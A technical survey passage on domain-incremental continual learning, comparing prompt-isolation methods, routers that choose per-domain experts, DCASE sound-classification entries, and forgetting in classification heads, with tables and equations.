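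Accuracy on BigGAN fell by 1.75 points when SAN was added. If the SAN expert did no better than guessing on BigGAN images, sending about 3.6% of them to it would be enough to cause this drop. With domain labels, GauGAN returns to its initial 99.85%, and BigGAN's final accuracy is higher than when the model first learned it. This is the check proposed earlier for premise 1, and the lost accuracy comes back, so the model got worse without overwriting anything.

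Switching can also help. Wang and colleagues tested the model on fakes from StarGAN, another face generator that the model had never trained on. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 92.6% when the model added its expert for WhichFaceIsReal.

The largest loss in the table is on SAN, the last domain, because some of its images were already going to older experts when it was added. This loss isn't forgetting, since no training came after SAN, so the 0.7 points of forgetting in the results table don't include it. SAN is a small domain, though. If every test image counts equally, accuracy is 92.5% with labels and 91.5% without them.

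The same gap appears on DomainNet in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. The experts of the image-only version averaged 69.3% with labels. Without labels, the model averaged 67.0% on each domain right after learning it and 65.8% at the end. Choosing the expert therefore lowered the average by 3.5 points, of which only 1.2 appeared as a decline after learning.

### The case against isolation

The most common objection to S-Prompts is that isolating each domain's prompts prevents them from using what was learned in other domains. The prompts for photographs are learned from scratch, even though the model has already learned what bicycles look like in clipart. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, add that tasks differ in difficulty, so the same fixed set of prompts is more than some tasks need and too little for others.

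Another complaint is that the model must store an expert for every domain. The amounts are small so far. In the rerun, the image-only version added 1.65 million numbers for all six DomainNet domains, or about 2% of the backbone. About 96% of these are in the heads, and only about 37,000 are in the prompts. The original paper's figure of 52,224 added numbers per domain excludes the head. With hundreds of classes and many domains, most of the added storage is therefore for separate heads, which the CLIP version avoids.

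### A shared pool with a router for each task

Li and colleagues propose a compromise called Hash, in which all tasks use one pool of 15 prompts, but each task learns its own rule for choosing among them. The rule, which they call a router, is a matrix $W_t$. It turns each token $h_i$ of the image into a score for every prompt, and the scores are averaged over the $L$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{h_i W_t}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \tilde p = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top 2}} \alpha_k\, p_k$$

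The weights $\alpha_k$ come from a softmax over the two highest scores. The combined prompt $\tilde p$ enters the attention step as a prefix.

The old prompts remain trainable, so new tasks can overwrite them. To limit this, Hash counts how often the model has used each prompt. It multiplies the gradients of the most-used prompts by 0.1 and subtracts 0.4 from their scores, which steers new tasks toward other prompts.

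A model with a shared pool must still recognise the task. The supplement to *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* describes a small extra classifier that predicts the task from features computed without prompts. The model then uses that task's router. To train this classifier without old images, Hash stores statistics of each class's features and samples artificial features from them.

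Nearly all of the evidence comes from tests with new classes. The most informative comparison is with HiDe-Prompt, the method from which Li and colleagues built Hash, because it gives each task its own prompts:

| Version | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiDe-Prompt (separate prompts) | 92.6 | 75.1 |
| Shared pool without protection | 88.6 | 77.0 |
| + lower scores for popular prompts | 94.2 | 78.1 |
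| + smaller gradients as well (full Hash) | 95.0 | 79.0 |

On CIFAR-100, plain sharing scored four points lower than isolation, and it did better only when Hash made tasks less likely to use and change the same prompts. Similarly, most of the benefit of L2P's pool came from a rule that kept tasks apart. On ImageNet-R, however, sharing beat isolation even without any protection, so it can help when the tasks have something in common.

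Li and colleagues ran only one test with changing domains, on CORe50, where Hash scored 87.9% and image-only S-Prompts scored 83.1%. The test used the protocol with held-out sessions, so the result is weak evidence about forgetting. They also left out the CLIP version of S-Prompts, which had scored 89.1%, though with a different backbone.

The rerun by Oh and colleagues fills part of this gap. They group Hash with the methods that keep separate parameters for each domain because it has separate routers, although its prompts are shared.

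| Method | DomainNet, right after learning (%) | DomainNet, final (%) | Office-Home, final (%) | CDDB-Hard, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Prompts, image only | 67.0 | 65.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 66.2 | 64.5 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Hash | 68.9 | 58.9 | 88.6 | 87.8 |

Hash learned the DomainNet domains better than either method with separate prompts, but then lost ten points, while those two lost less than two each. It ended last among the six methods in its group. On Office-Home it had the best score of all the methods that freeze the backbone, and on CDDB-Hard it was second only to Lamarck, the rerun's own method. So the answer to the question in the paper's title seems to depend on the domains. Sharing helps slightly when they are similar or few things need to change, but hurts a lot when they are as different as doodles and photographs.

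Oh and colleagues gave Hash a pool of 100 prompts, which may not suit the method. Li and colleagues had found little difference between 10 and 20 prompts and slightly lower accuracy with 25. The larger pool also reversed Hash's storage advantage. In the original Hash paper, the method needs fewer parameters than HiDe-Prompt, but in the rerun it stored 9.1 million numbers on DomainNet, against 5.7 million for HiDe-Prompt.

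### Reusing old knowledge without changing it

A new expert can learn from the old ones without altering them. The simplest way is to start it as a copy of the previous expert, which stays frozen. Lamarck does this with its prompts, heads and adapters. Oh and colleagues compared Lamarck with a version whose experts all start from the same initial values.

Given the domain label, the copied experts scored 0.1 points lower than the independent ones on DomainNet, 0.2 higher on Office-Home and 0.6 higher on CDDB-Hard. These small differences suggest that isolation did not waste much useful knowledge. However, these benchmarks may provide enough images to learn each domain from scratch, and copying could help more where images are scarce.

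Copying did help with images from earlier domains. On CDDB-Hard, later experts made by copying classified 82.1% of these images correctly, compared with 59.4% for independent experts. On DomainNet, the figures were 37.8% and 30.9%. A copied expert is therefore a better substitute when the model picks the wrong expert. This rarely matters with an accurate router, and copying raised final accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. When the last expert had to classify every image, copying raised accuracy by 17.8 points on CDDB-Hard and 6.2 points on DomainNet.

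Geng, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Language as an Anchor*, use language to connect separately trained experts, which they describe as "knowledge islands" when isolated. They rely on the relationships between class names, which stay the same across domains. For example, "bicycle" is closer in meaning to "motorbike" than to "banana", whether the image is a photograph or a doodle.

Their method, LAVA, feeds the class names through CLIP's frozen text network and records how similar each name is to every other. Each domain then learns its own prompt, a classifier and one visual anchor vector per class. Let $r_{\text{image}}$ be an image's similarities to all the visual anchors, and $r_{\text{text}}$ the similarities of its class name to all the names. An alignment loss pushes the first pattern towards the second:

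$$L_{\text{align}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(r_{\text{image}})\,\|\,\text{softmax}(r_{\text{text}})\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. The features themselves can differ between domains, because only the pattern of similarities has to match.

This makes the anchors of different domains comparable, and LAVA uses them to retrieve what it learned from earlier domains. Each anchor is paired with a second learned vector, a prototype that represents the same class in the same domain. The model compares an image with the anchors of all the domains learned so far, averages the prototypes with weights that depend on the similarities, and adds the result to the image's features. It can thus use what it learned from clipart when it processes a photograph of a bicycle. Training on photographs doesn't change the clipart vectors, and at test time the model processes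 a clipart image using only the vectors that existed when it learned clipart.

With CLIP as the backbone, LAVA reached 73.8% on DomainNet with 0.6 points of forgetting, compared with 67.5% and 0.7 points for S-Prompts. Its lead was much larger on ImageNet-R, where the domains are 15 artistic styles and it scored 80.9% against 41.2% for S-Prompts. But S-Prompts scored lowest of all the methods there, below even elastic weight consolidation at 47.1%, so much of that gap may be due to a weak baseline.

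Language explains little of LAVA's gain on DomainNet. Without the alignment loss, LAVA scored 73.6%, 0.3 points less. On a harder benchmark that mixes styles with image corruptions, the alignment loss raised the score by 1.4 points. Replacing the class names with random vectors lowered the score by 0.8 points on DomainNet and 3.8 on ImageNet-R, so the meaning of the names matters somewhat. Most of the six-point lead over S-Prompts must come from LAVA's other additions. Its separate classifiers may contribute, since Geng and colleagues describe their S-Prompts baseline as having a single classifier for all domains.

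LAVA also makes the storage problem worse. For the 15 domains of ImageNet-R, it trains 7.1 million parameters, against 0.3 million for S-Prompts, and the number grows with every domain. Geng and colleagues suggest that future work could merge the vectors of similar domains. They also warn that the class relationships may not carry over to extremely stylised or artificial images. Deepfake detection would also be hard for LAVA because it has only two classes, real and fake, so the text network supplies a single similarity between names, which leaves almost no pattern to match.

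## Recognising the domain of a test image

Separate experts protect old domains only if test images reach a suitable expert. Premise 4 in the case for prompts is that a model can find the right prompt without a domain label. In a per-domain method, a rule called the router picks one expert for each test image. The premise fails if the router's mistakes lower accuracy a lot, which depends on more than how often it is wrong.

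### Expert error and routing loss

A per-domain method can misclassify an image because the router picks an unsuitable expert, or because even the expert trained on the image's own domain gets it wrong. Oh and colleagues separate the two by running every stored expert on every test image. If $a_{e,j}$ is the accuracy of expert $e$ on domain $j$ after the last stage, the accuracy with domain labels is

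$$\text{own-domain accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{j,j}$$

and the final error splits into two parts:

$$100 - \text{final accuracy} = \underbrace{(100 - \text{own-domain accuracy})}_{\text{expert error}} + \underbrace{(\text{own-domain accuracy} - \text{final accuracy})}_{\text{routing loss}}$$

On CDDB-Hard, the Lamarck method has a final error of 7.06%, of which 5.22 percentage points come from expert error and 1.84 from routing loss.

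The routing loss is itself a product of two things:

$$\text{routing loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} m_j\,c_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the share of domain $j$'s test images that go to another domain's expert, and $c_j$ is the accuracy lost on those images by not using their own expert. Papers on routers usually report $m_j$ or its complement, the selection accuracy, but most of the disagreement in this literature is about $c_j$.

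### Why the wrong expert can be right

A misrouted image is certain to be misclassified only when the experts have no classes in common. If the correct expert is right 90% of the time and the router misroutes 10% of images, accuracy then falls by 9 points. If the experts share their classes and the wrong expert still classifies 80% of the misrouted images correctly, accuracy falls by only 1 point. Wang and colleagues got poor results when they tried S-Prompts on new classes, which they attributed to greater sensitivity to wrong identification.

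Choosing an expert without domain labels can even improve accuracy. Oh and colleagues found that the image-only version of S-Prompts scored slightly higher on CDDB-Hard with one of their routers than with domain labels, because other experts correctly classified some images that the expert for that domain got wrong.

Using the wrong expert lowers accuracy less when its domain is similar to the image's own. In the CLIP version of S-Prompts, the nearest-centre rule assigned 26% of GauGAN images to other experts, yet domain labels would have raised accuracy on GauGAN by only half a point. The rule assigned 34% of SAN images to other experts, and domain labels would have raised accuracy on SAN by 17 points. GauGAN is similar to BigGAN, another of the five sources. An expert trained on GauGAN alone classified 88% of BigGAN images correctly, but it was within a point of chance on the other three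 sources.

Wang and colleagues also tested S-Prompts with the domain chosen at random, and with a majority vote of all the experts:

| CLIP version of S-Prompts | CDDB-Hard (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random expert | 80.1 | 49.9 |
| Majority vote of all experts | 65.5 | 58.9 |
| Nearest centre | 88.7 | 67.8 |

They took the 80.1% as a sign that wrong identification does not fundamentally affect the method. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 65.5% below it. When a majority of the five experts is wrong, at most two are right, so a uniform random draw picks a correct one at most 40% of the time. Even if all five experts were right whenever the majority was, random selection could average only 65.5 + 0.4 × 34.5 = 79.3%. The real ceiling is lower, because the GauGAN expert performs at chance on three of the five sources. Either the expert was not drawn uniformly for each image,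 or one of the figures is wrong.

The DomainNet figure is easier to believe. *Boosting Domain Incremental Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model reaches 70.6% when given domain labels. Choosing an expert at random lowers this by about 21 points, to 49.9%. A random choice is right one time in six, so the wrong experts must average about 46%, far above the 0.3% expected from guessing among 345 classes.

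### The Mahalanobis rule

The nearest-centre rule can choose the wrong domain because an image's features depend on the object it shows as well as its style, and the object often makes the larger difference. For example, the features of a clipart banana may be closer to the average for photographs than to the average for clipart.

Suppose each image is represented by two features. The first mostly reflects the object and has a variance of 16 within each domain, and the second mostly reflects the style and has a variance of 1. Clipart averages (0, 0) and photographs average (4, 4). A clipart image at (5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 25.25 from the clipart average and 13.25 from the photograph average, so the nearest-centre rule misclassifies it as a photograph. Dividing each feature's squared difference by its variance before adding gives 1.8 for clipart and 12.3 for photographs, so the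 image goes to the clipart expert.

The Mahalanobis distance does this for all 768 features at once and also allows for correlations between them. The router of Oh and colleagues picks

$$\rho(x) = \arg\min_{e}\,(z-\mu_e)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_e), \qquad \Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}S}{d}\,I$$

where $z$ is the image's normalised feature vector from the frozen ViT without prompts, $\mu_e$ is the average of $z$ over the training images of domain $e$, and $S$ is the covariance within domains, pooled over all domains so far. The last term, with $d$ = 768 and $\lambda$ = 0.01, adds a little variance in every direction so that $\Sigma$ has a stable inverse. The rule needs no training and no stored images. The pooled covariance has about 590,000 entries, less than 1% of the backbone's size.

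With the same features and one average per domain, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance reduced the share of images assigned to the wrong domain from 36.6% to 17.5% on Office-Home and from 18.5% to 6.5% on CDDB-Hard. However, the Mahalanobis distance needs enough data to estimate the covariance. When the covariance was fitted on only two images per domain, the error rates rose to 63% on Office-Home and 37% on CDDB-Hard.

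### Trained routers

A router can also be a small classifier trained to predict an image's domain. It is also prone to forgetting, because the clipart images are no longer available when the photographs arrive, and a classifier trained only on photographs will label every image a photograph. Trained routers differ mainly in what they use in place of the old images.

SOYO, the method of Wang, Song and colleagues, uses artificial features. After each domain, it fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the features of that domain's images and keeps only the mixture's parameters. When the next domain arrives, it draws as many artificial features from each old mixture as there are new images, and trains the selector on both. The selector combines features from the middle and the end of the network, since earlier blocks hold more information about colour and texture:

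$$x_D = x_{12} + g_1(x_6) + g_2(x_{12})$$

Here $x_6$ and $x_{12}$ are the features after blocks 6 and 12, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are small two-layer networks, and a linear layer turns $x_D$ into one score per domain. On DomainNet, SOYO identified the correct domain for 85.4% of images, compared with 82.8% when it used block 12 alone. The training-free rules in the paper's comparison, none of which used a covariance, were correct for between 79.6% and 80.6%.

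HiDe-Prompt separates recognising the task from classifying within it. It trains a head to predict the task from features extracted without prompts, and uses the prediction to choose the prompt. Because each domain's part of the classifier was trained separately, scores from different parts may not be comparable, so a second step, classifier alignment, retrains the classifier on artificial features that represent all tasks so far. In the version that Oh and colleagues ran, the classifier has a separate output for every combination of domain and class. "Clipart bicycle" and "photographed bicycle" both count as "bicycle", so a wrong guess about the domain at this last step does no harm if the class is right.

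G2D (2025) goes further and generates whole images. According to Oh and colleagues, it fine-tunes a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on each domain and trains its router on the generated data. They left G2D out of their comparison because it relies on this second pre-trained model, so it has no scores under the same protocol.

All these routers pick a single prompt or expert. *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (2025) argues that selecting only one becomes inflexible as experts accumulate. Its method instead trains a selector to mix the experts, again using artificial features, which are sampled from a separate Gaussian for each class in each domain.

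### Is selection the main problem?

In a paper subtitled "Selecting the Optimal Parameters is All You Need", Wang, Song and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a per-domain method depends on how well it learns each domain and how well it selects parameters at test time. They say that most research has focused on learning, and that selection inevitably gets worse as domains accumulate. Their evidence is that accuracy is still lower when the domain label is missing. PINA-D in the table is another per-domain method.

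| Final accuracy on DomainNet, ViT backbone | Original selection (%) | SOYO's selector (%) | Domain labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Prompts, image only | 50.6 | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| PINA-D | 62.2 | 65.3 | 70.6 |

The original rules lose about 8 points, and SOYO recovers between a third and two fifths of that loss. Its selector also helps in other tasks. In object detection across photographs, clipart, watercolours and comics, it raised selection accuracy from 77.1% to 96.7% and brought the score to within 0.3 points of the score with domain labels.

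Oh and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the experts rather than the router limit accuracy. They applied the Mahalanobis rule to four sets of experts: S-Prompts, SOYO, Lamarck, and Lamarck with prompts only. The routing loss was at most 2.6 points on DomainNet, 1.2 on Office-Home and 1.8 on CDDB-Hard.

SOYO was also retrained with its own selector, which allows a direct comparison on the same experts. The losses below follow from its accuracy on each domain.

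| Routing loss of SOYO's experts (points) | Trained selector | Mahalanobis rule |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Office-Home | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| CDDB-Hard | 8.9 | 1.7 |

The training-free rule does at least as well as the trained selector everywhere, so these results give no reason to think that a router has to be trained. The gap on CDDB-Hard is less impressive than it looks, because four fifths of the selector's shortfall comes from SAN, which has 33 test images. The selector may also have been disadvantaged by its training, which lasted 30 epochs here and 100 in the original paper, with a lower learning rate.

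The two papers report similar misrouting rates on DomainNet. SOYO's selector misroutes 14.6% of images in its own paper, and the Mahalanobis rule misroutes 15.4% when every domain counts equally. But S-Prompts loses 5.0 points of accuracy with SOYO's selector and only 2.5 with the Mahalanobis rule, or about 34 and 16 points when averaged over the misrouted images alone. The experts also differed between the papers, as S-Prompts with domain labels reached 58.3% in one and 69.3% in the other. Training may therefore explain part of the difference in loss, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

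The claim that the experts limit accuracy also needs qualifying. Expert error on DomainNet is about 28 points for Lamarck, eleven times its routing loss, but nobody knows how much of that error any expert could remove. A fairer measure, which Oh and colleagues also use, is how much accuracy changes when one set of existing experts replaces another. Excluding full Lamarck, the best and worst sets differ by 3.4 points on DomainNet, 1.8 on Office-Home and 2.1 on CDDB-Hard. These differences are only a little larger than the routing losses. None of the benchmarks has more than six domains, so these results cannot show whether selection fails over long sequences.

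A router could in principle be more accurate than one that always sends an image to its own domain's expert. On CDDB-Hard, all five of Lamarck's experts misclassify only 1.8% of images, so a router that always found a correct expert would reach 98.2%, compared with 94.8% when domain labels are used to choose the expert. This upper bound is generous because, with only two classes, some expert will often be right by luck.

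Premise 4 holds well enough for the image benchmarks. Routers often fail to recognise the domain, but these errors lower a simple router's score by only one to three points.

### What a misrouted image costs

Oh and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis rule misroutes 11.9% of test images on DomainNet, 16.2% on Office-Home and 3.6% on CDDB-Hard. These percentages weight every image equally, whereas final accuracy weights every domain equally, so the table uses the same weights for both to calculate how much accuracy Lamarck loses per misrouted image. The table's last column shows the average loss if every wrong expert were equally likely.

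| Benchmark | Misrouted, average over domains (%) | Routing loss (points) | Loss per misrouted image (points) | Loss at an average wrong expert (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 15.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 35 |
| Office-Home | 17.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 8 |
| CDDB-Hard | 6.5 | 1.8 | 29 | 27 |

Office-Home has the most images routed to the wrong expert but loses the least accuracy from these errors. Its four domains all show everyday objects, so an expert for one does nearly as well on the others.

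On DomainNet, sending images to a wrong expert at random would greatly reduce accuracy, but most of the router's errors do little harm because they are between domains that look alike, whose experts can classify each other's images reasonably well. The most common error is to send a painting to the photograph expert. The other experts misclassify most doodles, but doodles look so different from everything else that the router sends only 0.1% of them to the wrong expert.

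CDDB-Hard lacks this pattern. The traces that reveal one generator's fakes may be absent from another's, so the wrong expert can be close to guessing at random. But the 29-point figure depends heavily on SAN, which accounts for 1.6 of the 1.8 points of routing loss, equivalent to two or three of its 33 test images. If every test image counts equally, the routing loss is about 0.4 points overall and about 10 points on misrouted images.

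### Experts that start from their predecessors

A method can also reduce the harm done by misrouted images instead of reducing their number. Lamarck's copied experts have this effect, and HiDe-Prompt copies its prompts in the same way. For example, the photograph expert starts as a copy of the doodle expert and is then trained further, so whatever it retains about doodles helps with any doodle routed to it by mistake.

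Copying helps most at later experts, which can retain something about earlier domains. Earlier experts were never trained on the later domains, and copying lowers the loss at these experts by less on DomainNet and Office-Home, and not at all on CDDB-Hard.

| Average loss at a wrong expert (points) | Independent experts | Copied experts |
|---|---|---|
| Later expert, DomainNet | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Later expert, Office-Home | 13.4 | 5.0 |
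| Later expert, CDDB-Hard | 38.5 | 15.8 |
| Earlier expert, DomainNet | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| Earlier expert, Office-Home | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Earlier expert, CDDB-Hard | 37.8 | 38.9 |

Some of this could be due to which domains come late, so Oh and colleagues also trained on CDDB-Hard in reverse to compare the same pairs of domains in both orders. On ten pairs, a wrong expert lowered the score by 21.7 fewer points when it was trained after the image's domain than when it was trained before. On the ten opposite pairs, the difference was 11.1 points.

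The gain in final accuracy from copying is roughly the share of images sent to later experts, multiplied by how much copying reduces the accuracy lost on those images. On CDDB-Hard, that reduction is 23 points. The Mahalanobis rule sends only 1.3% of images to later experts, which predicts a gain of 0.3 points. The measured gain was 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.75 across seeds. When the router had only two images per domain to learn from, it sent 18.4% of images to later experts. This predicts a gain of 4.2 points, and the measured gain was 4.4. The direction of the routing error matters. When an extra 30% of images were deliberately sent to later experts, the gain rose to 5.6 points, but when they were sent to earlier experts, it was 0.5.

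Copying therefore limits the harm from a poor router, but it can also reduce accuracy. On DomainNet with the Mahalanobis rule, a version of Lamarck that copied the prompts but reinitialised its adapters for each domain scored 0.4 points higher, because its experts were better on their own domains.

### A harder case: sound

Routing looks like a more serious problem in sound classification. DCASE, an annual challenge on recognising sounds, introduced a domain-incremental task in 2026. *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Systems learn ten classes, such as barking, footsteps and speech, in three domains, D1 to D3. Entrants may not use outside data or pre-trained models. They receive recordings from D2 and D3, but for D1 they receive only a network that the organisers trained on it.

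The organisers' baseline keeps that network and learns separate normalisation layers for each domain, which rescale the signals inside it. At test time, it runs the recording through each domain's layers and keeps the most confident answer, meaning the one with the lowest entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

On the development data, which cover D2 and D3, the baseline scored 52.5%, or 63.8% when given the correct domain. Casciotti and colleagues attribute most of the weak performance to wrong domain inference, and suspect that the rule is biased towards D1 because all the other layers were trained on it. The routing loss of 11.3 points is far larger than any in the image experiments with the Mahalanobis rule. But expert error, the 36.2 points that remain when the correct domain is given, is about three times as large.

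Many entrants focused on routing, including Li, Chen and Li (2026) in *Domain-Calibrated Routing and Parameter-Isolated Training for Domain-Agnostic Incremental Audio Classification*. The results and abstracts that DCASE published include two informative cases that support different conclusions.

A team from Brussels kept the baseline's structure and replaced only the lowest-entropy rule with a small trained model that combines the outputs for all three domains. It officially scored 70.6%, against 60.4% for the baseline. Adding adapters for each domain to the network barely improved the result further. These results support the view that routing was the bottleneck, although a model trained to combine outputs can also correct the experts' mistakes.

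Divakar, Bajwa and Joshi instead blamed the small number of parameters available for each domain. They added adapters, made a few other changes to training, and reached 68.5% on the development data without domain labels. The baseline reached only 63.8% with domain labels, so even a perfect choice among its three sets of layers could not have matched that result.

These are the official scores on all three domains for the baseline, the Brussels entry and the four best teams:

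| Entry | D1 (%) | D2 (%) | D3 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: one classifier on all experts' features | 87.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| 2nd: separate adapters, ensemble of models | 91.7 | 79.7 | 62.4 | 78.0 |
| 3rd: experts mixed by distance to each domain | 88.8 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 76.9 |
| 4th: experts mixed by a trained router | 80.3 | 82.6 | 62.5 | 75.1 |
| Brussels: trained combination of outputs | 87.3 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
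| Baseline: lowest entropy | 89.2 | 49.7 | 42.2 | 60.4 |

The third and fourth entries weight the experts instead of choosing one. The Mahalanobis rule has no obvious counterpart here because it needs an average feature vector from every domain, which entrants could not compute for D1 without recordings. It also works better with a strong pre-trained network, which the rules forbid.

The winning system, described by Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *Parameter Isolation with Domain-Specific Experts for Incremental Audio Classification*, does not use routing. Every recording passes through all three experts, and a single classifier takes their joined features, 10,240 numbers, as input. The difficulty is instead in training, because the old recordings are gone when a new expert is added, so the classifier has no examples of the features that expert would have produced for them. Park and colleagues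 train a small network to predict these missing features from the older experts' features. They also generate artificial recordings by adjusting random noise until a frozen expert assigns it to a chosen class, and mix these into the new expert's training data.

On the development data, a single system averaged 72.5% without either technique, 74.6% with the artificial recordings, 76.8% with the predicted features and 77.9% with both. Filling the gaps with each class's average features from the new domain, instead of predicting them, lowered the score to 70.4%. The experts in this system are whole networks rather than a few added layers, so its win comes partly from stronger experts and partly from not having a router.

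## Forgetting in the classification head

Park and colleagues needed predicted features because they used a single classifier for all three domains and no longer had the old recordings. Shared-pool methods have the same problem because every domain relies on the classification head's weights, but each stage trains those weights only on the newest domain's images. The S-Prompts ablation on fake images showed how much a model can forget this way even when every old prompt is intact.

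### A moving boundary

Suppose a frozen network reduces each image to a single number, and the head labels the image "bicycle" if that number is above a threshold and "spectacles" otherwise. Training sets the threshold midway between the two classes' numbers in the training data.

| Domain | Spectacles | Bicycles | Threshold after training on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doodles | 1 | 5 | 3 |
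| Photographs | 4 | 8 | 6 |

After training on doodles, the threshold is 3 and the model classifies every doodle correctly. But photographed spectacles, at 4, are on the wrong side, so training on photographs moves the threshold to 6. Doodled bicycles are still at 5, so the model now misclassifies them as spectacles. If the classes are equally common, accuracy on doodles falls from 100% to 50% without any change in the features.

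Refitting the threshold with the doodles would bring accuracy back to 100%. A threshold of 4.5 would work for both domains, but training on the photographs alone gives no reason to choose it. If photographed spectacles were at 5.5 instead, no single threshold would work for both domains, and joint training would fail too.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call forgetting shallow if it appears in the network's outputs but a new linear head trained on the old data can recover the loss. They call it deep if the features no longer separate the old classes. When they trained whole networks on tasks that shared a head, they found a large gap between shallow and deep forgetting. In the domain-incremental setting, networks trained from scratch had a lot of deep forgetting, but pre-trained ones had almost none.

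Refitting the head often recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), accuracy on a first group of classes fell from 85% to 63% after training on a second group, but the drop was only 5.7 points with a refitted head. The drop was larger in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), where accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero and a new head brought it back to 41.5%.

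A successful refit shows that the features still separate the old classes, though they may have changed considerably. It doesn't show that the model remembered anything, since pre-training may have supplied those features. Features can also be forgotten. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) cites a study that found severe forgetting in the features of models pre-trained on half of the dataset.

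### Pairing every backbone with every head

Another way to separate the two causes is to save the prompted backbone and the head after each stage, and then test every backbone with every head. This needs no further training. Here is an invented result for the first of three domains:

| Accuracy on domain 1 (%) | Head from stage 1 | Head from stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from stage 1 | 90 | 65 |
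| Prompts from stage 3 | 86 | 60 |

The model lost 30 points in total. Restoring the old head on the final backbone recovered 26 of them, while restoring the old prompts under the final head recovered only 5. In this case the head caused most of the forgetting. The two recoveries need not add up to the total, because a head and prompts that were trained together may work better together.

For the same reason, low accuracy in a mixed pair is hard to interpret. It may mean that information is gone, or only that the head and backbone don't match. But if the old head is still accurate on the final backbone, the prompts have preserved the information that head uses.

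In *Residual SODAP*, Oh, Bae and Shin (2026) applied the test to a prompt method from the OS-Prompt family. The model learned to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in three image collections in turn: ISIC, HAM and DERM7. Combining the three saved backbones with the three saved heads gave nine pairs. Swapping the head lowered accuracy more, and more consistently, than swapping the backbone. They conclude that prompts largely preserved the features while the head got worse, and that the head "can be a dominant source of forgetting".

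The frozen ViT is the same at every stage, so their "backbones" differ only in the prompts and other small trained parts. The experiment is also small. DERM7 has 504 images, and a tenth of them are used for testing, so each test image accounts for about two percentage points.

Oh, Bae and Shin credit the approach to Liu, Parisot and colleagues, in *More Classifiers, Less Forgetting*. That paper trains several extra heads on the same features and uses them to constrain later training when new classes arrive. It argues that heads matter, but its experiments do not swap saved backbones and heads.

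A closer forerunner is the reset test in Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu's *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020). After training a network on a second task, they reset blocks of layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much more of the first task's accuracy than resetting the lowest. Each task had its own output head, which they did not reset, so the test could locate forgetting only within the feature layers.

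*Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) swapped parts of an object detector between training stages. The detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its outline. Using region proposals from later training stages barely changed an earlier model's performance. The part that adjusts outlines also showed little forgetting, but the classifier deteriorated rapidly. The paper does not explain the difference.

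### Matching the old head on artificial features

If the head forgets because its training lacks the old features, one remedy is to generate substitutes. In *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to generate features for old classes, since features are much easier to generate than realistic images. A second loss kept the feature extractor close to its earlier state, because old features are of little use to a new head if the extractor no longer produces them.

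Residual SODAP uses a simpler generator. It protects the head in five steps:

1. At the end of a stage, it freezes a copy of the head, $h_{\text{old}}$. It also records the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of each entry of the features for every class $c$, and merges them with the values from earlier domains.
2. The new head, $h_{\text{new}}$, starts the next stage as a copy of the old one.
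3. For each training batch, the method draws as many artificial features as there are real images. It picks a class at random, with equal chances for rare and common classes, and computes $\tilde f = \mu_c + \epsilon \odot \sigma_c$, where $\epsilon$ is a vector of random draws from a standard normal distribution.
4. It passes each artificial feature through both heads and penalises the difference between their predictions.
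5. It applies the same penalty to the real features of the new images and adds the ordinary classification loss, with weights that the method learns during training.

The penalty on $K$ artificial features is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = \frac{\tau^2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{old}}(\tilde f_k)}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{new}}(\tilde f_k)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

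where $\tau = 2$ makes the predicted probabilities less extreme. In the threshold example, artificial doodled bicycles would fall near 5. The old head calls them bicycles, so the penalty resists moving the threshold past them. The penalty on real features is less helpful there, because the old head's mistakes on photographs conflict with the labels, as in learning without forgetting.

The method keeps one mean and one variance per class, regardless of the number of domains. With the 345 classes of DomainNet and features of width 768, that would be about 530,000 numbers, or 0.6% of the backbone's parameter count.

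### When the Gaussian assumption fails

Steps 1 and 3 assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution whose entries vary independently. This assumption is unlikely to hold once the method merges several domains. If spectacles had a feature value of 1 in doodles and 4 in photographs, the merged Gaussian would be centred on 2.5, where there are no spectacles. A class can also have several clusters within one domain. In the paper's retinal images, one class combines mild, moderate and severe disease.

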